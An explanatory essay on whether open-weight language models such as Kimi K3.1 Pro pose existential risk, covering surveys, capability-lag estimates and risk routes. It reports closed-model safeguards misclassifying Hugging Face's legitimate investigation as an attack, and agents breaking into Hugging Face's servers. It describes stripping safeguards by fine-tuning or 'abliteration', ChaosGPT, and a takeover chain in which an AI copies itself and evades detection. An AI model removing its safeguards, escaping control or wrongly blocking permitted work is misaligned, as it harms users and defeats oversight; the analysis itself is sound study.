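# Are the most capable open-weight language models an existential risk?

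## What is being claimed when an open model is called an existential threat?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks unaided. People use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, who can monitor, restrict or withdraw access. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a strong recent example. Some people think that publishing the weights of the strongest open models endangers humanity's survival. Many researchers disagree, at least about the models released so far, though some of them still expect later releases to be dangerous. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the sentence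 "open models are an existential threat" to make several different claims.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. Developers who call a release "open" have often published the weights and little else. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* uses "open-source" more strictly, for models that also come with their source code and full training data. An outsider with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for that reason, and because the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model. Public debate and survey questions use the two terms interchangeably, which makes survey answers harder to interpret.

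*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish downloadable models, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. More people can access these models, customise them further, and adapt and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot rescind access, and cannot monitor or moderate use. Arguments that the models are dangerous rely mostly on the last two properties.

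A company that regrets a closed release can switch the service off the same day. Once weights are public, anyone can copy them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives a safety update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a closed model stays closed only as long as its developer's security holds. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about leaks. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

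A developer who releases a model's weights also loses control of its safeguards. A model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen because training shaped its weights that way, and anyone who has the weights can change them. One method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training, here on examples where the model complies. Another is "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and removes it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, tested several open-weight models with her team and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost", as she put it in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, brings up more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can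 lack oversight*. Users can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. It could do this because the requests ran through its own systems. Moonshot cannot see requests to a copy of Kimi that runs on someone else's hardware. But closed models can also be tampered with, as Guerra herself pointed out, and the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of open models at the frontier (the level of the strongest models at a given time) to come chiefly from well-resourced actors.

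### Existential, catastrophic and marginal risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover.

COVID-19 was a catastrophe in this sense, but not an existential one, because humanity could recover from it. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* puts the toll at twenty million lives and sixteen trillion dollars. About one person in four hundred died, but the world's population kept growing and no country permanently stopped functioning. If AI systems took permanent control of armies, power grids and factories, that would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived, because no later generation could undo it.

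Catastrophic and existential risks are easy to confuse when discussing weapons. An engineered pathogen might kill fewer people than COVID-19 did or might, in principle, kill everyone. Someone who warns that an open model will help terrorists make one has described a catastrophic risk. To show that the risk is existential, they must also explain why the disease would reach everyone or why the survivors could not rebuild.

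A third term, marginal risk, means the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a textbook, or a closed model that someone has tricked, gives the same dangerous advice, then publishing another model that gives it adds little risk. Marginal risk can even be negative. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. Many of the researchers who play down the danger of current releases argue that the marginal risk is low, which can be true even if a model is quite dangerous in absolute terms.

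### Three claims under one name

Calling an open model an existential threat can mean any of three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false. The *present-model claim* is that today's best open models could themselves end humanity or permanently take control from it. The *indirect claim* is that releasing these models raises existential risk by spreading know-how or by speeding up the competition to build something more powerful. The *future-model claim* is that some later open model will be an existential threat.

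It is hard to find a named researcher who claims that present open models are an existential threat. The most quotable warnings make weaker claims. Harris's line "Open-source AI is uniquely dangerous", which appears in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), only compares open-source AI with other AI, as does "more risk by definition", from Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen. Tech Policy Press recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", which is a warning about where it was heading.

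Some people who deny the present-model claim are among those most afraid of AI takeover. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) calls for all frontier development to stop because of the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain the result. But danielms writes that current open models are "not about to start recursively self improving", since they lack the intelligence and cannot work for long enough at a stretch. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models, which is a reason for some caution, though danielms also calls for shutting down the industry's most profitable activity. Scott Alexander, whose widely read blog Astral Codex Ten is close to the AI safety movement, reaches a similar conclusion in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He considers the takeover threat from open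 weights limited and finds misuse by people more troubling. Guerra is also careful in her claims about biological weapons. She says that information from a model is one small step on a long pathway that also includes getting materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing it.

The indirect claim is older. Alexander recalls that he and several others objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open. They pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to take vast amounts of computing power, and people who download a model today can, in his words, "use it but not improve upon it". danielms gives the same reason. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, list the risks that open release makes worse. They deliberately omit loss of control,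 in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, because they found no "substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

That support is weaker than it may sound, because Z.AI publishes open models itself and hardly anyone has looked for the missing evidence. The argument from computing power also answers only half of the claim. It covers hobbyists, but not a rival company or government that owns large data centres and can study a published model, or a closed developer that hurries because a free competitor is close behind. It is unclear how large those effects are, or whether they raise or lower the risk.

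The future-model claim has the most defenders, and the best-known is probably Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In November 2026 he told ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, that within a year open-weight models could become so capable that releasing them would be comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. He said users could strip the safeguards and make biological weapons. In the English summary, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he suggests building an unremovable security lock into the chips, since nobody can contain the software. Others tie the danger to a particular ability rather than a date. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that publishing the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction "would be irresponsible", and gives expert-level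 skill in virology as an example. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) puts the turning point at "powerful offensive capabilities" and says the benefits of openness may well outweigh the harm until then.

Most of these warnings are about catastrophe: they describe weapons that could kill very many people, but give no argument that this would lead to extinction. Russell does believe that AI could end humanity, and says so in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, but he is talking there about superintelligence, regardless of who owns it.

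Fewer critics flatly deny the claim about future models. Some of those who do deny it doubt that language models will ever become that capable. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most tasks. Such doubts are relevant to takeover but much less so to misuse, since a model need not match people at everything to help someone with a virus. Critics more often dispute what should be done about the risks. For example, the companies behind a July 2026 letter defending open weights conceded "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban.

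Each side complains that the other argues against the wrong claim. In an online debate after Meta released its open model Llama 2 in 2023, one participant objected that open-source advocates keep rebutting the claim that current systems create serious biological risk, when "nobody serious" makes it. Another replied that safety advocates themselves switch between talking about present and future models. This critic cited someone who had worked on a paper about future open models but had apparently said that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. The critic added that nobody would say which future systems would be acceptable to publish, and that this uncertainty was a large part of what worried defenders of open weights.

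The complaint is fair about extinction, but the reply is more convincing about vagueness, and it has become stronger since it was made. A sentence written in 2023 about "future frontier models" now plausibly covers models that anyone can download, even though its writer never said that the threshold had been crossed. People can test a particular model for a named ability, as in the virology example, but they can never disprove a claim that refers only to "the future".

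### How many researchers is "many"?

No one seems to have surveyed researchers yet on whether publishing today's best open-weight models raises the risk of human extinction. Any claim about what "many" of them think therefore has to rely on answers to related questions and on views that people have put their names to.

The largest related survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. Most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. The team did not define "open-source", so some respondents may have been thinking of published code and others of published weights. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential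 risk and 10.6% named malicious use.

The other 96% did not necessarily reject existential risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may still worry more about disinformation. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The answers are also dated. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

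In a differently framed survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was about 5%, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats the respondents as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the published version of the survey paper, also warns that expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting. The bigger limitation here is that the question covers all AI, so a respondent could answer 5%, or 50%, and attribute all of that risk to closed laboratories.

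The survey that most directly addresses open release is small and was never meant to represent the field. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, picked 92 experts on AI safety and governance in 2023 and heard back from 51. One of the fifty statements was that leading laboratories "should not open-source powerful models" unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), reports that this statement ranked 37th by average agreement and that 13.7% of respondents, or seven people, disagreed. The statement is about who carries the burden of proof, and a respondent could endorse it while thinking every model published so far harmless. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also mentions a poll in which experts split over a policy to prevent catastrophe, a ban on future open models that could be used for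 weapons of mass destruction.

Counting signatures is not much more informative. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the main early paper urging caution, has 22 authors. CBS News counted more than 70 companies on the July 2026 letter, but that does not show how many researchers agree with it. Russell told NDTV that over 1,000 researchers at frontier laboratories had signed a letter about AI's enormous risk to humanity, but that letter, too, was about AI in general. Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, and he knows of none that makes opposing them a centrepiece.

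So it is reasonable to say that many people reject the present-model claim, chiefly because even people who expect AI to be lethal decline to make it. Nobody has shown that they are a majority, although it would be surprising if they were not. There is no reliable count for the indirect and future-model claims. Settling the matter would require a survey in which respondents estimate the probability of extinction twice for a particular model, once with its weights public and once with them withheld.

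## How capable are the best open models, and how far are they behind closed ones?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the strongest open-weight model as of early December 2026. It trails the best closed models, and 2026 estimates of the gap range from about two months to about eight, depending on the measure.

### The leading open models in December 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model and almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Moonshot released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The new model is the same size, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it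 as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when the developer has it practise tasks and rewards success.

The extra practice seems to have made the model more dependable in long jobs. Agent Arena ranks models that carry out tasks with software tools, using signals from real sessions such as complaints, praise and failed commands. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than the average model over more than 17,500 sessions, compared with 0.9% better for Kimi K3. That put K3.1 Pro first among open models and 13th overall.

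These scores (in percent) come from Moonshot's own comparison with other models, which IT之家 also reprinted. The first three models are open and the last two are closed.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
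| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about as well as the best closed model in the first three rows, but at most slightly more than half as much in the last two. Moonshot chose the tests, and its rivals soon released newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, days after the Kimi weights, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

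The other leading Chinese open models are Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4 family. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April, but an October version of its newer V4.1 Flash has the highest DeepSWE score in the table. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* also includes Tencent's Hy4, which came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals. Alibaba publishes many popular smaller models, but its strongest new model, Qwen4-Max, is closed.

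The strongest European model is Mistral Large 4, with a trillion parameters. Mistral published the weights of an improved version around the start of November, after three more weeks of post-training, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). It claimed first place among open models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and another coding test. Its blind comparison covered only three open rivals, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the claim may not hold against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

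Large American open models are rarer. The biggest original ones from the first seven months of 2026 were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion. Most other American releases above 100 billion parameters adapted Chinese models, according to a Hugging Face report covered by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Amazon has since unveiled its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

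According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. By contrast, it says nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

### How to calculate the lag

The simplest method scores every model on the same index and counts the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap this way. GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, the first closed model to match its score. The leading closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the age of the matching closed model when GLM-5.2 came out, so it doesn't measure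 how long GLM-5.2's developer will need to reach 60.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). Its scores from May 2026 allow a worked example:

- GPT-5 (closed, 7 August 2025): 150.00
- Gemini 3 Pro (closed, 18 November 2025): 153.45
- GLM-5.1 (open, 7 April 2026): 149.94
- Kimi K2.6 (open, 20 April 2026): 151.60

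Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November. Closed models had therefore been ahead of Kimi K2.6's level for five months (153 days) when it was released.

One day earlier, on 19 April, the best open model was GLM-5.1, which scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. Closed models had been ahead of GLM-5.1's level since 7 August, so the lag was 255 days, or over eight months. The next day, Moonshot released a model that scored 1.66 points higher, which cut the lag by more than three months.

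The 0.06-point difference is statistically meaningless, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 alone runs from 147.55 to 157.07. Epoch therefore treats close scores as ties. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. It calculates the lag this way for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the results.

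The result is an average lag of four months, which rises to six if Epoch requires the open model to score higher outright. The headline figure therefore counts an open model as caught up even when it may not have the higher score, and that choice alone can account for two months of the difference between published estimates.

Epoch AI also reports that the gap averaged 8 points over the same period, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025.

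Comparing the two averages gives only weak evidence that the gap grew, because the first covers almost three years and the second covers five months. The scale has also changed. Epoch originally compared 7 points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but its May 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart. A long average also obscures how much the lag varies. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama 3 405B, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, while DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

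### Why some estimates are longer

Open models are about six months behind closed ones, and the gap is relatively stable, according to an analysis apparently by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. PulseAugur summarises it in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. Part of its explanation is that developers can train too closely towards public benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. A developer can do this without cheating, by concentrating on the skills it knows the popular tests reward.

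Private tests offer a check on public benchmarks because developers have not seen the questions. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the two and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that ratio held for Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But private tests may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which may serve a version that performs worse than the original. Epoch accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its estimate may be too short.

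The gap also widened when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of it. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of the wider gap comes from better closed models and some from the new tests, which include one for how often a model makes things up. These scores don't show how much each contributed.

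The lag also depends on the skill being measured. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), puts it at two to five months on a combined leaderboard, according to the news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In the same report, GLM-5.2 beats Claude Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that open models were about seven months behind in September at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For cyberattack skills, estimates of the lag from Epoch and the UK AI Security Institute mostly fall between four and seven months.

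Long tasks require more general reliability, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months in that analysis, so the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the closed model can manage twelve hours of work, the open one can manage about seven.

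Ordinary users may hardly notice such differences. Arena's main leaderboard rates models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1482 points and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked slightly below the older Kimi K3, though the difference was within the margin of error. These votes are a poor guide to dangerous capability, because most people do not ask questions hard enough to separate the models.

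All of these comparisons leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic, for example, restricts its Mythos models to verified organisations, and developers may have stronger systems they have not announced. So the true lag between open and closed models is probably longer than any published figure.

### Did Kimi K3 narrow the lag?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios relied on an Arena ranking to declare that China had "just erased America's AI lead". By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot itself wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed Sol and Fable.

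The best evidence against a sudden leap is Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index. thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that the score falls between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 161 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. thezvi's median guess for the lag is six months, with a minimum of four. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised by the model but put its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) about eight months behind. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, thought the model was roughly where he would have expected on the curve.

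A model can be on trend and still narrow the lag if open models are improving faster than closed ones. thezvi thinks the gap in months was the smallest yet, down from roughly eight months at the time of R1. Mozilla's analysis also suggests the lag is shrinking, with the length of tasks that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates, the lag would soon disappear. Artificial Analysis's November scores show no sign of this, even allowing for the change of test.

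Kimi K3's size probably explains much of what it achieved. thezvi thinks its practical performance is probably close to what one should have expected of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and expects that Moonshot won't be able to make such a jump again for some time. According to Moonshot itself, better design and training also made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved through post-training without getting larger.

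The timing of releases exaggerates changes in how far open models lag behind closed ones. As the Kimi K2.6 example showed, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops suddenly. People tend to write about it just after the drop. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that commentators kept announcing that China was catching up, even though evaluations over the past year kept showing Chinese models behind.

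Based on this evidence, the best open models seem to be four to six months behind closed ones in general ability. The lag seems shorter on popular coding tests and longer on unfamiliar or very demanding work.

### What distillation is said to have contributed

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. If most of the progress in open models comes from distillation, closed developers could slow that progress by guarding their outputs, and open developers would have trouble ever taking the lead. Guarding outputs will not change much if distillation contributes little.

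thezvi is confident that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude models, probably Fable above all, but equally confident that this is "nothing close to the whole story". The evidence is circumstantial. Kimi K3 resembles Claude in its scores on a test of flattery, for instance. Some testers also found it oddly weak at computer security for a model so good at programming, and one suggested that Moonshot could not copy security skills from Fable because Fable refuses such requests. That is clever, but another tester placed Kimi K3 close to GPT-5.5 on a private security test, so the weakness itself is in doubt. Even a real weakness could simply mean that Moonshot trained it on little security work.

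Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, does not think distillation explains away Kimi K3's performance. When he used it for coding, he found it about as good as the best public models of early 2026. His view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain if people dismissed Kimi as a copy. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that distillation produced Chinese labs' big advances in recent years, though it says several leading labs deny this.

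The coming months may offer a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and closed developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if these measures work. But the United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of computing power. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was reduced distillation or a shortage of chips.

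## How could an open release lead to extinction or permanent loss of control?

People who fear open models describe four main routes by which a downloaded model could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers: a pandemic weapon, a crippling cyberattack, an AI system that nobody can switch off, and a faster race to build something more powerful. None of these is a forecast. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and offers them "as possibilities that we can work to avoid". Each route requires every event in a chain to happen. Publishing a model's weights makes some of those events more likely and hardly affects others.

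Extinction is the hardest part to argue for, because humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and ended up thinking that extinction would be immensely difficult but possible. Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Engineered diseases and the deliberate mass production of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could each plausibly kill everyone.

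Vermeer's team ignored outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Those would be existential catastrophes too, and they matter most for the last two routes.

### A pandemic weapon

For an open model to cause extinction through disease, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Someone removes the model's safeguards and gets help that they could not have found elsewhere.
2. That person wants to kill on a vast scale and previously lacked only the skill.
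3. They obtain materials, make an agent that works and release it before anyone stops them.
4. The disease spreads around the world faster than people can contain it.
5. It kills everyone, or leaves too few people to rebuild.

Whether a model's weights are open matters most while an attacker is still developing a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Some of those safeguards are filters that run alongside the model on the company's computers, so anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out. A closed model would be as useful to an attacker only if they could bypass its safeguards repeatedly, perhaps over months, without the provider noticing. Once the attacker has a working weapon, its spread depends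 on biology and public health, regardless of who hosts the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks we have been protected so far because making a plague takes skill, and people with that skill rarely want to commit mass murder. They probably have good careers and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that capable AI will give a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, thinks few groups want to build a "super virus". He was commenting on the forum essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, which criticises such scenarios for leaving out open models. He wrote that he would worry much more if someone showed him, say, ten groups that wanted to build one and lacked only the expertise a language model could provide.

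The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, may be one such group. Amodei thinks that attackers like these didn't use a contagious disease because they couldn't make one. But one cult in thirty years is far fewer than ten groups, and Kokotajlo asked about groups that exist now. Such groups are hard to count because people who want to kill millions have good reason to hide it.

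### Why biology may favour the attacker

The industry letter defending open weights claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get COVID-19 vaccines into use quickly. A virus spreads by itself, but defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get doses to billions of people.

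This asymmetry would exist even if every model were closed. It matters for open weights because, if the vaccine will come too late, someone has to stop the attacker earlier. Refusals, filters and account bans are among the few tools for doing so, and publishing the weights removes them.

Amodei treats the asymmetry as a hypothesis to be tested, and his company competes with open models. He also compares the fastest form of attack with one of the slowest forms of defence. Within days, people can stay at home and wear masks, and governments can close borders. These measures did not stop COVID-19, but they could determine whether anyone survives a much worse pandemic.

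Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might eventually be enough to revive the species. He thinks engineering could push lethality close to 100%. Even then, the attacker would need a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. An AI system that controlled physical infrastructure might be able to do this, but a lone attacker with a laptop probably could not.

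"Mirror life" might remove that obstacle. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and existing organisms might be unable to digest them or fight them off. They could crowd out other life, so isolated communities would not be safe. Nobody has made one, and scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 thought that creating them was plausibly one to a few decades away. In *AI 2027*, though, a closed model can supply plans for one in February 2028. According to the forum essay, if open models lag closed ones by a year, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029.

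### Cyberattacks on what societies depend on

A cyberattack would threaten humanity's future only if it disabled so much, in so many countries, that nobody could rebuild. The attacker would need a model that can break into well-defended systems, and enough computing power to run many copies of it. The attack would have to hit electricity, water, payments and communications almost everywhere at once, even though different countries use different equipment and software. The damage would then have to become permanent before engineers could restore these systems by hand or from backups.

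Open weights help attackers break into computer systems, because no provider sees their requests. They help less with attacks on a huge scale. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), an earlier essay by the same forum writer, noted that open weights give weaker actors a model but not the hardware to run many copies of it. Another replied that someone who wants instructions for a weapon, and a little help with laboratory mistakes, needs hardly any computing power. A shortage of hardware therefore protects against mass cyberattacks much better than against biological attacks.

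Some governments have both computing hardware and hackers. The forum writer worries about what North Korea, Iran or Russia could do with a model only a year behind the frontier, even if they could never train one themselves. If they could steal a closed model, it would be almost as useful to them.

The most dramatic evidence about cyber risk came from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that it showed frontier models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He compares today's AI to cars and aeroplanes, which can kill large numbers of people, and thinks models may later threaten humanity itself. He also considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, and thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up.

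A cyberattack might do more harm by starting a war. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that they badly needed to know who was responsible. An open model could make this harder to work out, because there may be no company with records of who used it. If a government blamed the wrong country and retaliated with nuclear weapons, many more people would die than in the original attack. By Vermeer's analysis, some people would probably still survive, so this route is much more likely to lead to catastrophe than to extinction.

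### An AI system that nobody can switch off

In April 2023, an anonymous developer connected a language model to software that let it act by itself and told it to "destroy humanity". The project, ChaosGPT, caused no serious harm because the model was far too weak. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes this case and concludes that someone will probably try each possible use of AI agents at least once.

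That undermines a common assumption. Researchers on AI "control" look for ways to use a powerful system safely even if it has harmful aims, and they mostly assume that whoever runs it wants to stay in control. Anyone can run an open model without taking any precautions. For this to end in permanent loss of control, several more things would have to go wrong:

1. The system pursues a harmful goal, because its operator set one or because its training went wrong.
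2. It earns or steals money and computing power, and copies itself to machines that its operator doesn't control.
3. People, and the AI systems that work for them, fail to find and stop the copies.
4. It takes over armies, industry or infrastructure and can keep them running without human help.

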